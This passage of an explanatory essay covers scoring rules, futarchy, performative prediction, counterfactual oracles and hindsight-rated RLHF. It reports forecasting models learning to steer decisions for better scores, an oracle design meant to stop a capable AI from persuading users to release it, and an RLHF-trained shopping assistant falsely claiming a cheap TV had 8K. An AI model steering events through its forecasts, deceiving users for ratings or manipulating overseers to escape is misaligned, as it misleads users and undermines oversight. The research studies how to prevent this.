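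Hudson points out that the less likely a plan is to be chosen, the more training data a developer needs before the model learns anything from it. An expert may also doubt a human principal's promise to carry out a terrible plan, and would then have no reason to forecast that plan carefully.

### Paying for results

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer keep the choice deterministic and change what the expert is paid for. The expert recommends a plan, the principal follows it, and the expert's pay depends on how well things turn out. In the simplest version, she gets a fixed share in the project. She therefore wants the project to go well and recommends the best plan she knows, but the principal doesn't learn how good it is.

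The principal can learn how likely the expert thinks her recommended plan is to succeed by selling the expert shares in it at a rising price. Suppose each share pays 1 point if the plan succeeds and nothing if it fails, and the price of the next fraction of a share is half the number she already holds. An expert who believes that plan A has a 50% chance keeps buying until the price reaches 0.50, when she owns one share. She has paid 0.25 and expects the share to pay 0.50, so her expected profit is 0.25. If she recommended plan B, which she gives a 10% chance, she would buy only a fifth of a share and expect a profit of 0.01. These are the same payments as under the Brier score with a success bonus. The principal can infer her estimate from the number of shares she buys, and the expected profit gives her a reason to recommend the best plan.

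With more than two outcomes, each share pays according to how much the principal values the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a scheme can give the expert a strict incentive to reveal the best plan and its expected value, but not to reveal more detail about what the plan will lead to.

Suppose one plan is certain to make a profit of $5 million and another is equally likely to make $10 million or nothing. A principal who cares only about average profit is indifferent between them. If the expert were also paid for accuracy about the spread of possible profits, and so earned more from the certain plan, she would recommend that plan even if the risky plan's average were slightly higher. The principal would then get the worse plan. The expert's expected payment therefore has to be the same for all plans with the same average profit.

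In Savage's result, a forecaster has a reason to be exact where the graph curves upwards. Here the graph is flat across all forecasts with the same expected value, so an expert can misstate how risky her recommended plan is without losing anything, provided she gets the average right and doesn't rule out an outcome that could occur.

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the ordinary Brier score can reward an expert more for recommending a bad plan than the best one. Suppose the best plan leads to one of ten outcomes with equal probability, and a bad plan always leads to the same bad outcome. In the version of the score where higher is better, honest forecasts earn 0.1 on average for the best plan and 1 for the bad one. Rewarding the expert for the plan's results instead favors the best plan, but doesn't check the forecast's details. When there are several experts, Oesterheld and Conitzer add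 that none should be able to bet against the project, because anyone holding such a bet would gain from bad advice.

The principal must also assign a value to every result. This is easy for a firm that wants to raise its share price, but harder for the company moving its servers, which has to weigh downtime against a lower bill. Hudson considers it a serious obstacle for advanced AI, since people struggle to write down everything they care about. The scheme can also go wrong if the chosen plan changes what the principal wants or makes the principal less able to report the outcome honestly. An expert paid according to the principal's reported satisfaction would profit from either.

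### Setting forecasters against each other

In Hudson's proposal, at least two forecasters predict the results of every plan. Once the outcome of the chosen plan is known, each forecaster receives her own score minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters, one gains exactly what the other loses. Choosing a more predictable plan improves both scores, so neither gains an advantage. The proposal doesn't require choosing plans at random or assigning a value to each outcome.

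The principal combines the forecasts "optimistically", believing the more favourable forecast for each plan and then choosing the plan that looks best. Suppose both forecasters give plan A no chance of success and plan B its true 10%. The principal would carry out B, and both forecasters would score zero. But if one of them instead gave A its true 50%, the principal would believe her and choose A. Her expected loss would be 0.25 and her rival's 0.50, so her expected score would rise from zero to 0.25.

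Exaggeration fails too. If both forecasters say that B has a 90% chance, either can correct her own forecast to 10%. The principal still believes the other forecaster and carries out B, so the honest forecaster's expected loss is 0.09, compared with 0.73 for her rival.

Hudson proves that these incentives lead to the best plan whenever the forecasters are in equilibrium, meaning that none of them could do better by changing only their own forecasts. In every equilibrium, they all forecast that plan honestly. Their forecasts for the other plans may still be wrong, but not by enough for a rival to gain from having one of those plans chosen. Hudson also proves that a symmetric rule can be quasi-strictly proper only if it is zero-sum, so a developer can't expect these incentives to appear by accident.

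When forecasters disagree and the principal believes the most favourable forecast, one foolishly optimistic forecaster can determine which plan is chosen. With two forecasters, the principal can average the forecasts instead, if the principal's preferences satisfy a standard condition called independence. With more than two, averaging works if groups of forecasters can change their reports together, or if the principal occasionally leaves one forecaster out at random.

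A principal who also wants reliable forecasts for the runners-up can choose at random, but only among acceptable plans. Catastrophic plans are then never chosen, which removes the worst drawback of Chen and colleagues' method. Hudson suggests using this in AI training, where a model might propose many actions but only one can be tried, so forecasts would have to stand in for the results of the rest. Having many options needn't be a problem, because a principal could find the best of 1,000 plans in about ten rounds by repeatedly asking about two halves of the remaining list.

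The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Without that assumption, a forecaster can gain by steering the principal towards a plan she knows more about than her rivals do. Suppose both forecasters know that plan A has a 50% chance, but only one knows that plan B has a 45% chance, while the other believes it has 10%. If both are honest, the principal picks A and both score zero. If the better-informed forecaster claims 51% for B, the principal picks B instead. Her error adds 0.06² ≈ 0.004 to her expected loss, while her rival's error adds 0.35² ≈ 0.12 to the rival's. She therefore gains about 0.12 by getting the principal to choose a slightly worse plan. Hudson lists differences in information as a subject for future work.

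The experiments tested part of this in a simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities of the outcomes, which depended on the action and on eight facts about the situation. A simulated principal favoured the actions that looked best. Hudson trained forecasting models with the logarithmic score and deliberately let training account for how a forecast would change the principal's choice.

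Without a safeguard, the models became very accurate about whichever action the principal took. Their accuracy across all the actions rose and then dropped sharply, and the principal's results levelled off early. As a forecast for an action got worse, the model gained more by making sure nobody chose that action. Models trained on the zero-sum score kept improving on both measures, and so did the principal's results.

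One zero-sum version had a model compete against an identical copy. Another got two different forecasts from one model by randomly switching off some of its connections, to imitate forecasters who disagree. The second version was better at retraining models that had already learned to manipulate. It also beat training in which the forecasts could no longer influence the choice, which the identical-copy version only matched. But the disagreement was random, so neither forecaster had a lasting advantage to exploit, unlike in the 45% example. The simulated principal also chose partly at random, so the experiments didn't test the strict rule of always taking the best-looking action.

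### Prices that depend on why an action was taken

A market can produce conditional forecasts without a new scoring rule. For example, traders can buy contracts on what a company's share price will be if it replaces its chief executive. If the company keeps the chief executive, the organisers refund the traders. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to guide decisions, and he later called government by this method "futarchy".

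In his lecture slides *Conditional Markets*, Hanson explains how to get the same information from ordinary contracts. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a government moves troops to a border costs 50 cents, and one that pays $1 if the government moves troops and war follows costs 14 cents. The implied chance of war if the troops move is 14/50, or 28%. If a contract on war without a troop movement costs 6.5 cents, the implied chance of war if the troops stay is 6.5/50, or 13%.

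These prices could be exactly right even if moving troops never raises the risk of war, though they seem to imply that it more than doubles the risk. The following table describes such a case. The two situations in it are equally likely, and only the government knows which one it faces.

| Situation | Chance that troops move | Risk of war if they move | Risk of war if they stay |
|---|---|---|---|
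| Tense | 90% | 30% | 40% |
| Calm | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If the troops move, a trader can infer that the situation is probably tense, so the right forecast of war is 28% (0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10%). If they stay home, the situation is probably calm, and the right forecast is 13% (0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 10%). The prices reflect both the circumstances in which governments move troops and how the troops affect the risk of war. A government that kept its troops home in a tense situation because 13% is lower than 28% would face a 40% risk of war instead of 30%.

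Statisticians call this confounding, and *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) applied the idea to futarchy. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight compared conditional markets to observational studies, which record what happens to people who do something but don't show what would happen if others did it. Dynomight's more forceful 2025 post, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, gives the example of a market on Tesla's share price if the board fires Elon Musk. Firing him might help the company a little. But if traders had heard rumours that the board's chair wanted to ruin him, his dismissal would suggest that the rumours were true and that she might go on to damage Tesla, so the price could fall.

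### The dispute over futarchy's flaw

Dynomight argues that the problem remains even when the market makes the decision and nobody's private motives or information can affect it, because the final price contains information that a trader doesn't have when she bids.

In the argument's example, coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B always lands the same way, and traders think there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. The organisers will flip the coin whose contract has the higher price when the market closes, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund all bets on the other coin. A trader who wants heads should prefer coin A, but a contract on coin B is worth more. This is because the contract pays $1 if other traders discover that B always lands heads and push its price up, while the buyer gets a refund if they discover that it always lands tails and its price falls.

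*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes how Bolton Bailey ran this experiment on Manifold. Under the rules, traders would learn the truth about coin B 24 hours before trading closed. Until then, they priced B far above A, although everyone knew A was more likely to land heads.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepted that the early prices were biased, and attributed this to traders setting them before new information arrived and the decision being made after. The closing prices did not have this bias. If B turned out to be the coin that always lands heads, the market would choose B, and otherwise it would choose A. The overall chance of heads was therefore 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 84%, compared with 60% for flipping A without waiting.

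Dynomight had already designed a harder case. Every day the organisers draw a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, they close the market at once. If it is 2, they reveal the truth about coin B. Otherwise they do nothing. The decision is equally likely to come before or after the information, and traders don't know which it will be.

Write h for the chance that B is the heads coin and x for a fair price before anyone knows. If the market closes first while B has the higher price, the contract pays $1 with probability h. If the truth comes out first, it pays $1 with probability h and otherwise returns the price x. Setting the price equal to the average payment gives

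x = ½h + ½(h + (1 − h)x), so x = 2h / (1 + h).

For h = 59%, the price is 74 cents. Choosing B over A lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point if the market closes first, but B would also win with a lower h. For h = 45%, the fair price is 62 cents, which still beats coin A's 60, so following the market would mean flipping a coin with a 45% chance of heads instead of one with a 60% chance.

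One of Dynomight's commenters objected that a market may overprice unlikely options and still rank the best one first. In the commenter's example, a market on cancer treatments might overprice amputating the left leg, because the contract pays only if later scans show that amputation is the right choice. But if the price rose so high that surgeons might operate before the scans, traders who expected the treatment to fail would sell. The best option can still come out on top this way, but the 45% coin shows that the selling isn't always strong enough to prevent a mistake.

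Dynomight also proved that no change to the payments can ensure that traders always bid their overall beliefs about a plan's success. If the organisers cancel all bets whenever the final price falls below a set level, what would have happened in those cases doesn't affect anyone's payment. Two traders who agree about the remaining cases will therefore bid the same, even if they disagree about the cancelled ones and so about the overall chance of success. Chen and colleagues use similar reasoning when they require every plan to have some chance of being chosen. A principal can pick the best plan even if traders don't always bid their overall beliefs, so the theorem alone doesn't show that futarchy makes bad choices.

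Hanson's remedies are all meant to stop the decision from depending on anything that the prices leave out. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he recommends letting people with inside information trade and announcing a decision just before making it. If government insiders traded in the troop example, the prices in a tense situation would show a 30% risk of war with the troops and 40% without, which is the comparison the government needs. When nobody knows the best time to decide, the organisers could open a new market at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options.

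Another remedy is for the government to commit to rolling two dice and, if both show a one, flipping a coin to decide whether to move the troops. Traders could bet on the outcome in that case. Because the coin toss doesn't depend on how tense the situation is, the prices would average over tense and calm situations in equal measure, giving a 20% risk of war if the troops move and 25% if they stay. But a double one comes up only once in 36 rolls on average, and the organisers would refund the bets the rest of the time, so traders would have little reason to study the question. The government would also have to be willing to use a coin toss for a decision that affects the risk of war.

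The posts disagree less than their titles suggest. Hanson's remedies correct most of the bias when a committee announces a decision time, reads the prices and acts on them at once. They help much less when a president might act at some point over the next year, for reasons that traders can only guess. Many of the conditional markets that people quote are of this second type. Better timing also doesn't remove the last forecaster's incentive to change the decision in the market for solar and wind power, because that incentive doesn't come from a lack of information. Having many small traders weakens the incentive, since few of them can move the price far enough alone to change the decision.

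Dynomight pressed Hanson in the comments on whether market prices converge on the effects of an action. Hanson replied that they converge on whichever conditional forecast wins bets, and that decisions should use the same forecast. The troops example shows that his reply holds only under his conditions on information. Without those conditions, the forecasts that win bets are 28% and 13%, and acting on them makes war more likely.

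### Whether a forecast for an untaken plan can be true

If the principal carries out plan A, there will never be an outcome to compare with the expert's forecast that plan B had a 10% chance of success. It isn't obvious that the forecast can still be right or wrong.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave one answer in the 1930s. He treated a conditional forecast as a bet that both sides call off, with all stakes returned, if the condition isn't met. He likewise gave conditional statements three possible values, so "if we carry out plan B, it will succeed" is true if B goes ahead and succeeds, false if it goes ahead and fails, and void if it never goes ahead. On this view, the 10% forecast was neither correct nor incorrect, but it could still have been unreasonable, for instance if it ignored the evidence or conflicted with the expert's other forecasts.

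A price in a refundable market is not simply the probability that some statement is true, even a statement nobody can check. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1976 why no single statement can always have the same probability as a conditional forecast. Take the forecast that a die will show a six if it shows an even number, which has a probability of 1/3. Suppose some statement C always had the same probability as this forecast, whatever else we learned. C would have to be certain if we learned that the die showed a six, and impossible if we learned that it didn't. The probability of C today would then equal the probability of a six, which is 1/6 and not 1/3.

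After the decision, people usually ask instead what would have happened if the principal had chosen plan B. An answer is a counterfactual forecast. Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 that such a claim is true if it holds in the possible world where B goes ahead that is otherwise most like the actual one. He assumed that there is always exactly one such world, so either "plan B would have succeeded" or "plan B would have failed" is true, although nobody can observe which.

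Lewis rejected that assumption in his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*. If a fair coin was never tossed, a world where it lands heads seems no closer to ours than a world where it lands tails. Lewis therefore held that "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false, and that the coin might have landed either way. Stalnaker later accepted that such ties can occur but concluded that the two claims are neither true nor false, though it is still true that the coin would have landed one way or the other.

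If plan B's success depends on chance in the same way, then on Lewis's view "it would have succeeded" and "it would have failed" are both false, so there is no outcome to score the forecast against. The claim that B would have had a 10% chance of success could still be true, since the situation might give it that chance in all the closest worlds, but a scoring rule needs an outcome to compare the probability with. The random choice that Chen and colleagues recommend gives the expert a reason to be honest before the draw, when any plan might still go ahead, but it doesn't supply the missing outcome. The reciprocal scoring of COVID-19 policies avoided this problem only by comparing the forecasts with one another.

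These theories also give different answers from market prices when there is plenty of evidence. Suppose the government in the earlier example moves its troops in a tense situation, and a reviewer later asks what the risk of war would have been if they had stayed. The market's figure was 13%, mainly because troops usually stay when things are calm. Lewis argued in 1979 that we should ordinarily keep the past as it was until shortly before the decision and change only what follows from deciding otherwise. On that approach, the situation is still tense and the risk is 40%. A reviewer who relied on the market would conclude that moving the troops had raised the risk from 13% to 28%, when the move had lowered it from 40% to 30%.

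## A forecast that changes the event it predicts

An expert's forecasts can change the outcome by changing which plan a principal picks, but a published forecast can change it even with no principal involved. Suppose a newspaper prints an AI system's estimate of the chance of a run on a bank, in which so many depositors withdraw their money at once that the bank can't pay them all. Readers who see a high estimate have reason to get their own money out first, which can make a run more likely.

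A performative prediction is one whose announcement changes the probability of what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as a promise, does something by being made. The change can make a forecast come true or make it wrong. In credit scoring, for example, customers may alter their finances to suit the model until its predictions are no longer accurate. A forecast that nobody reads or acts on changes nothing, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) is too broad in claiming that performative prediction occurs whenever a model's predictions concern people.

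A fixed point is a forecast that is still accurate after people have read and reacted to it. When a forecast affects the event it predicts, only a fixed point can be accurate.

### One accurate forecast and a better-scoring one

As before, q is the reported forecast and p is the true chance of the event, but p now depends on q. Suppose depositors react to the newspaper in such a way that

p = 0.2 + 0.5q.

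If the newspaper announces 0%, the chance of a run is 20%, and that chance rises by 5 percentage points for every 10 points added to the announcement. The only fixed point, where the announcement equals the true chance, is 40%, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The table splits the expected Brier loss for five announcements into the two terms from the original proof.

| Announced chance | True chance | Inaccuracy, (q − p)² | Unpredictability, p(1 − p) | Expected loss |
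|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The accurate announcement costs 0.24, while announcing 0% costs only 0.20 and leaves the true chance at 20%.

In the original proof, the forecaster could reduce only the inaccuracy term, because she could not change p(1 − p). Here she can reduce both, but she has to trade one off against the other. An announcement closer to 40% is more accurate, while one that makes a run less likely reduces p(1 − p) by making the event easier to predict.

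The penalty for inaccuracy is too small to keep the forecast at the fixed point, where the announced and true chances are both 40%. Announcing 39% instead lowers the true chance to 39.5%. The half-point error adds 0.000025 to the expected loss, but the change in the true chance subtracts 0.001025, about 40 times as much.

This lie prevents some bank runs only because of the numbers chosen. If depositors were more nervous, so that p = 0.3 + 0.5q, the only accurate forecast would be 60%. The best-scoring forecast would be 100%, and publishing it would raise the chance of a run to 80%.

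The logarithmic score reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the first example, announcing about 18% scores best, and the true chance is then 29%. Announcing 0% would risk an infinite penalty.

Over many similar banks, these lies would show up in the record. If an AI keeps announcing a 0% chance of a run and runs follow a fifth of the time, its forecasts are clearly badly calibrated. The expert who talked down a plan was harder to catch, because nobody carried out the plan she had lied about.

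### Why no scoring rule guarantees honesty

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that a better scoring rule can't fully solve this. For any strictly proper rule and any forecast other than 0 or 100%, there is a possible situation in which that forecast is the only fixed point but another forecast has a better expected score.

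The proof begins with an imaginary case in which every forecast comes exactly true, so p = q. Every forecast is then honest, and its expected score is its height on the curve from Savage's result. A curve that bends upwards everywhere can't have its highest point in the middle, so some other forecast has a higher expected score than, say, 40%. The proof then weakens the forecast's influence slightly by mixing a small, constant pull towards 40% into people's reactions. This makes 40% the only fixed point, but expected scores barely change, so the other forecast still scores higher. The bank example has the same form with a much stronger pull, since p is the average of q and 40%.

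A second theorem shows that this is the usual case. If people's reactions follow a smooth curve drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0 or 100%. As in the 39% calculation, the penalty for a small lie shrinks with the square of its size, while the gain shrinks only in proportion to its size. The honest forecast still scores best if the gain is exactly zero, which happens when a small change in the forecast would have no effect on the event, or when the fixed point lies at the bottom of Savage's curve, which is at 50% for the Brier score.

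The best-scoring forecast may still be close to the true chance if announcing it has little influence on the event. Influence here means the most that the true chance can move for each point of change in the announcement, which is 0.5 in the bank example. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under the Brier score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true chance is at most the influence multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. An influence of 0.5 therefore allows a gap of up to 25 points, and the gap in the bank example is 20. Under the logarithmic score, the limit is about 0.22 times the influence, or 11 points, and the gap in the bank example is almost exactly that. With an influence of 0.02, the gap is at most 1 point under the Brier score and half a point under the logarithmic score.

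The error also shrinks when many forecasters share the influence. In the paper's simplified prediction market, the published forecast is the capital-weighted average of the traders' reports, and each trader earns a score for her own report. The table applies this market to the first bank example, where the traders have equal capital, are scored with the Brier score, and know how depositors will react.

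| Number of traders | Published forecast | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 30% | 35% |
| 10 | 38.9% | 39.4% |
| 100 | 39.9% | 39.9% |

A trader who held most of the capital would bring much of the error back.

A forecast can be nearly accurate and still be far from the only fixed point. Suppose depositors follow the newspaper's forecast almost exactly. Announcing 0% gives a 2.4% chance of a bank run, and each extra 10 percentage points announced adds 9.7 points to that chance, up to a maximum of 80%. The only fixed point is 80%, where the expected Brier loss is 0.16. Announcing 0% is wrong by only 2.4 points and has an expected loss of 0.024, but it lowers the chance of a run to 2.4%, compared with 80% at the fixed point.

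For yes/no questions, a designer who knows an upper limit on the influence can make the gap as small as she likes with an exponential scoring rule. The penalty for an error of a given size grows very fast as the probability rises. If the influence is 0.5, the same small error must be penalized about 150 times as heavily at 75% as at 25% to keep the gap within 5 points, and about 72 billion times as heavily to keep it within 1 point. Nobody could pay a human forecaster on that scale, and a model trained this way might learn very little about the lower probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. With three or more possible outcomes, no scoring rule can keep the gap arbitrarily small, and the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to the influence when the influence is small.

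The paper's simulations give a rough idea of typical errors under the Brier score. For yes/no questions in which p rises in a straight line with q, the largest errors matched the theoretical limit up to an influence of 0.5. Beyond that they fell, because a very influential forecast comes close to making itself true. For questions with five outcomes, the researchers generated 1,000 random reaction rules and got results for 948. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, about the same as wrongly moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of cases, the distance was above 0.138. These figures show that large errors are easy to produce, but they don't measure how often such errors would occur in practice, because the reaction rules weren't based on data about real depositors or voters.

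### Which kind of training leads to which forecast

The theorems are about a forecaster who picks the forecast that scores best after accounting for the forecast's effect on the event. Oesterheld and colleagues contrast this forecast with a stable forecast, a concept from a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues. A forecast is stable if it scores best when the event's probability is held at the level the forecast produces.

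In the first bank example, announcing 0% isn't stable because it produces a 20% chance of a run, and if the chance stayed at 20%, announcing 20% would score better. Announcing 40% is stable because it produces a 40% chance, for which 40% is the best report. Under any strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

A trained model may end up with the best-scoring forecast or a stable one, depending on whether its training gives it credit for changing the event. Repeated retraining gives no such credit. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes a cycle in which a model's predictions change the world and developers then train the next version on data from the changed world. Suppose the first version's published forecast is 0% for a large group of similar banks, and a fifth of them suffer runs. The next version learns to predict 20%, which leads to runs at 30% of banks.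 Later versions predict 30%, 35% and 37.5%, halving the distance to 40% each time. This process converges on a fixed point, which is the stable forecast, whenever the influence is below 1.

Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, has the same tendency when it adjusts the model after every outcome. Under the Brier score, each adjustment moves the forecast up if a run occurred and down if it didn't. These adjustments cancel out on average only when the forecast equals the true chance of a run. The algorithm treats each outcome as given, so it doesn't reward the model for making a run less likely. Treutlein and Hudson call this a stop-gradient, because the calculation ignores how the forecast affects the outcome through the depositors. They prove a similar result for a design by Stuart Armstrong that trains each forecast on the average of all past losses. If its forecasts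 settle on a value between 0 and 100%, that value is a fixed point.

Reinforcement learning can lead to the best-scoring forecast instead. If the model sometimes announces 0% and sometimes 40%, its average loss is 0.20 after the first and 0.24 after the second, so training favors 0%. The model needs no information about why 0% scores better. Q-learning, a variant that estimates each forecast's expected score from random trials, leads to 0% too. A developer could also accidentally cause the problem by comparing several training methods and keeping the one with the best total score.

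The reinforcement learning in *Future-as-Label* avoided the risk of forecasts changing events because the events were already over when the model made its forecasts. The risk would arise if developers trained a model on open questions and published its forecasts before the answers were known. Even then, if training compares several attempts at a question using the same outcome, an attempt that makes the event more predictable gains little advantage, because the other attempts benefit too.

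Training on past events doesn't determine how a model will behave once people read its forecasts. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that such a model may learn to report its best estimate, because trying to influence events never improved its score in training. But Hudson points out that it might instead learn to search for the forecast with the best expected score. The two behaviors give identical results on historical data and differ only when the model has learned that its forecast can affect the outcome.

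No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether trained language models steer outcomes through their forecasts. Hudson's simulation with a principal comes closest. It shows that forecasting models can learn to steer when training rewards it, but it doesn't show that a language model trained on old news would. Researchers could test this by asking a model the same questions with and without telling it that thousands of depositors will read the answers. Evidence of steering would be a shift in its forecasts past the fixed point, in the direction that improves its expected score.

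### Accurate forecasts that cause harm

Even a model that always reports fixed points can do damage, because there may be several to choose from. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank whose depositors react according to

p = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so all three are fixed points. The table below also includes an announcement of 100%, which is not a fixed point.

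| Announced chance | True chance | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected score, although the bank will probably survive if the forecast is 10% and fail if it is 90%. A forecast of 100% scores best, and it makes a run almost certain.

Calibration can't reveal a bad choice between fixed points. If a newspaper announced 90% for a hundred such banks, about 90 would suffer runs, and its record would look excellent. Some fixed points do score better than others, but only because they are more extreme. Because Savage's curve bends upwards, a fixed point between two others always scores worse than at least one of them, as 60% does here.

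Training that leads to stable forecasts leaves it to chance which one the model reaches. If developers repeatedly retrain a model for this bank, a starting forecast below 60% drifts to 10%, and one above 60% drifts to 90%. Treutlein and Hudson still consider this safer than training for the best score, because the model reports its true beliefs and doesn't pick the fixed point to serve a goal. The method works well if the only fixed point is harmless, but someone has to check that before training.

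*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the same concern about advanced AI. A system built only to make correct predictions could in effect choose among self-fulfilling prophecies. If it aimed to maximize its long-term accuracy, it would also have a reason to make the world more predictable. A single forecast about one bank gives a system little of this power, but a widely used system forecasts many things at once.

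Accuracy after publication is the wrong goal for a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an AI about future risks want self-negating prophecies, which prompt someone to prevent the disaster. Suppose a regulator lends money to a bank whenever the published chance of a run is above 30%. The true chance is 5% with the loan and 60% without it. No forecast can match the true chance once published, because any forecast above 30% is too high and any other is too low. (Such a match, called a fixed point, is guaranteed only if small changes in the forecast never cause a jump in the true chance.) The regulator would most like to know the 60% figure, but announcing it has an expected Brier loss of 0.35. Announcing a figure just above 30% triggers the same loan with an expected loss of only 0.11, but conceals how much danger the bank was in.

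### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

The regulator wants to know what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed a counterfactual oracle to answer that question. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions.

1. The oracle writes down its answer, and a random draw decides whether to hide it. The chance of hiding it is small.
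2. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated process waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule.
3. If the draw doesn't hide the answer, the oracle receives a reward of zero and is shut down. Only then do people read what it wrote.

The oracle is scored only when its answer is hidden, and a hidden answer can't affect the event. The oracle therefore does best by reporting the probability of the event given that nobody reads its answer. Suppose the bank has a 30% chance of a run when the newspaper prints no forecast. The expected Brier loss in the hidden cases is (q − 0.3)² + 0.21, so the best report is 30%. The original proof works again because p no longer depends on q in any scored case.

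Armstrong and O'Rourke designed this for a very capable system that might want to escape human control. They assume that some answer would persuade its users to release it and that it would value release above all else. The design removes the motive to write such an answer, because the system's reward is settled before anyone reads it. This works only if the automated scoring cannot be manipulated.

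The main drawback is that the answers leave out the effects of publishing them. In the first bank example, printing the oracle's 30% raises the true chance to 35%. The 30% figure is the right one for a regulator deciding whether to step in, but a depositor who has just read it in the newspaper needs the 35%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same gap in an experiment. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which would earn between 0 and 25 if nobody saw the prediction. If people did see it, a company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. If the network publicly predicted 6 for a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the company earned 7.8. The only accurate public prediction for that company was 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. During training, the error fell to zero when the predictions stayed hidden but not when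 they were public.

Feedback is also scarce. If the draw hides one answer in 100, collecting 1,000 scored answers takes about 100,000 questions. Hiding more answers speeds up training but leaves users with fewer, and the draw may hide a warning when someone needs it. A forecast about 2050 could be scored only if nobody read it until 2050.

The automated process must also be able to find the answer to the question when nobody has read the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. Scoring gives the oracle an incentive to answer well only if someone tests the treatment in the hidden cases too. If doctors test only the treatments that the oracle recommends, the hidden cases produce no results to score.

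Users must also go without an answer when it is hidden. If the newspaper asks a second copy of the oracle instead, the first copy may anticipate this and forecast what will happen after readers see the second copy's answer. This brings back the influence that the design was meant to remove.

The same thing can happen without anyone breaking the rules. If two newspapers use separate oracles and each independently hides 1% of its answers, both answers are hidden only one time in 10,000. Each oracle is scored only when its own answer is hidden, and in 99% of those cases the public has read the other's forecast. Two similar models could then learn from each other's self-fulfilling forecasts. The newspapers could prevent this by using the same random draw, but they would have to know about each other and cooperate. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* says the design's safety depends on, among other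 things, interactions between oracles and how the model internally represents the case in which nobody reads its answer.

Later variants change how the oracle learns. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* has the oracle model a world in which no one reads its answer, so no real answers have to be withheld from users. The forecast then depends on how well the oracle can model that world. Armstrong (2019) concluded in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that the approach doesn't need a reward function and can also work with a system that only predicts the next items in a sequence.

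None of these versions can tell the newspaper what will happen after it prints the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, is rewarded for answers that people read, but it can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking it questions where naming an unlikely outcome can make it likely. Predicting a bank run can have this effect, even if the oracle can answer only "yes" or "no".

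## Advice rated after the user has seen the outcome

People want advice to affect what happens, so developers can't hide an adviser's answers the way they can hide an oracle's. Developers usually train advisers with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly or prefer to alternatives. Raters typically judge the answers at the end of the conversation, before anyone knows how the advice will turn out. An adviser can therefore earn a better rating either by giving better advice or by making the user more hopeful.

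Liang, Hu and colleagues studied this problem in *RLHS* ("reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation", Findings of ACL 2026). They propose showing evaluators a simulated outcome before asking for a rating.

### Claiming features that a product lacks

The main experiment takes place in a simulated online shop. A shopper who needs a certain feature chooses between three products. Only the assistant can see the full list of features, and for some products the list doesn't specify whether they have the one she needs. After talking to the assistant, she buys a product or leaves.

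Liang and colleagues measure how well the user did with a "true utility" score. The score is 0 if she leaves without buying and −1 if she buys a product without the required feature. If she buys a product with the feature, the score is the price of the cheapest such product divided by the price she paid.

In one example, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. Option A costs $1,860 and option C costs $1,438, and both have 8K. Option B costs $1,010, but its resolution isn't listed. C scores 1 because it is the cheaper of the two televisions listed as 8K, and A scores 0.77. An assistant trained on ratings from the end of the chat claimed that B was the cheapest 8K television, and the shopper bought it. An assistant trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome correctly recommended C.

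### Foresight value and hindsight value

Write s for the facts the shopper doesn't know, such as whether option B has 8K resolution. Write z for her state of mind after the chat, θ for her preferences, and U(s, z; θ) for the utility she can expect if the facts are s and she acts as z leads her to. Her foresight value is the utility she expects given her own beliefs, b:

Σ b(s | z) × U(s, z; θ).

The sum runs over all the possible facts. The hindsight value replaces her beliefs with those of a simulator, P:

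Σ P(s | w) × U(s, z; θ).

Here w is the simulator's information. In the first formula, the advice affects both what the shopper does and how likely she thinks a good result is. In the second, it affects only what she does, provided that w doesn't include the advice. The adviser still gets credit for steering her towards a good purchase, but no longer for merely raising her hopes.

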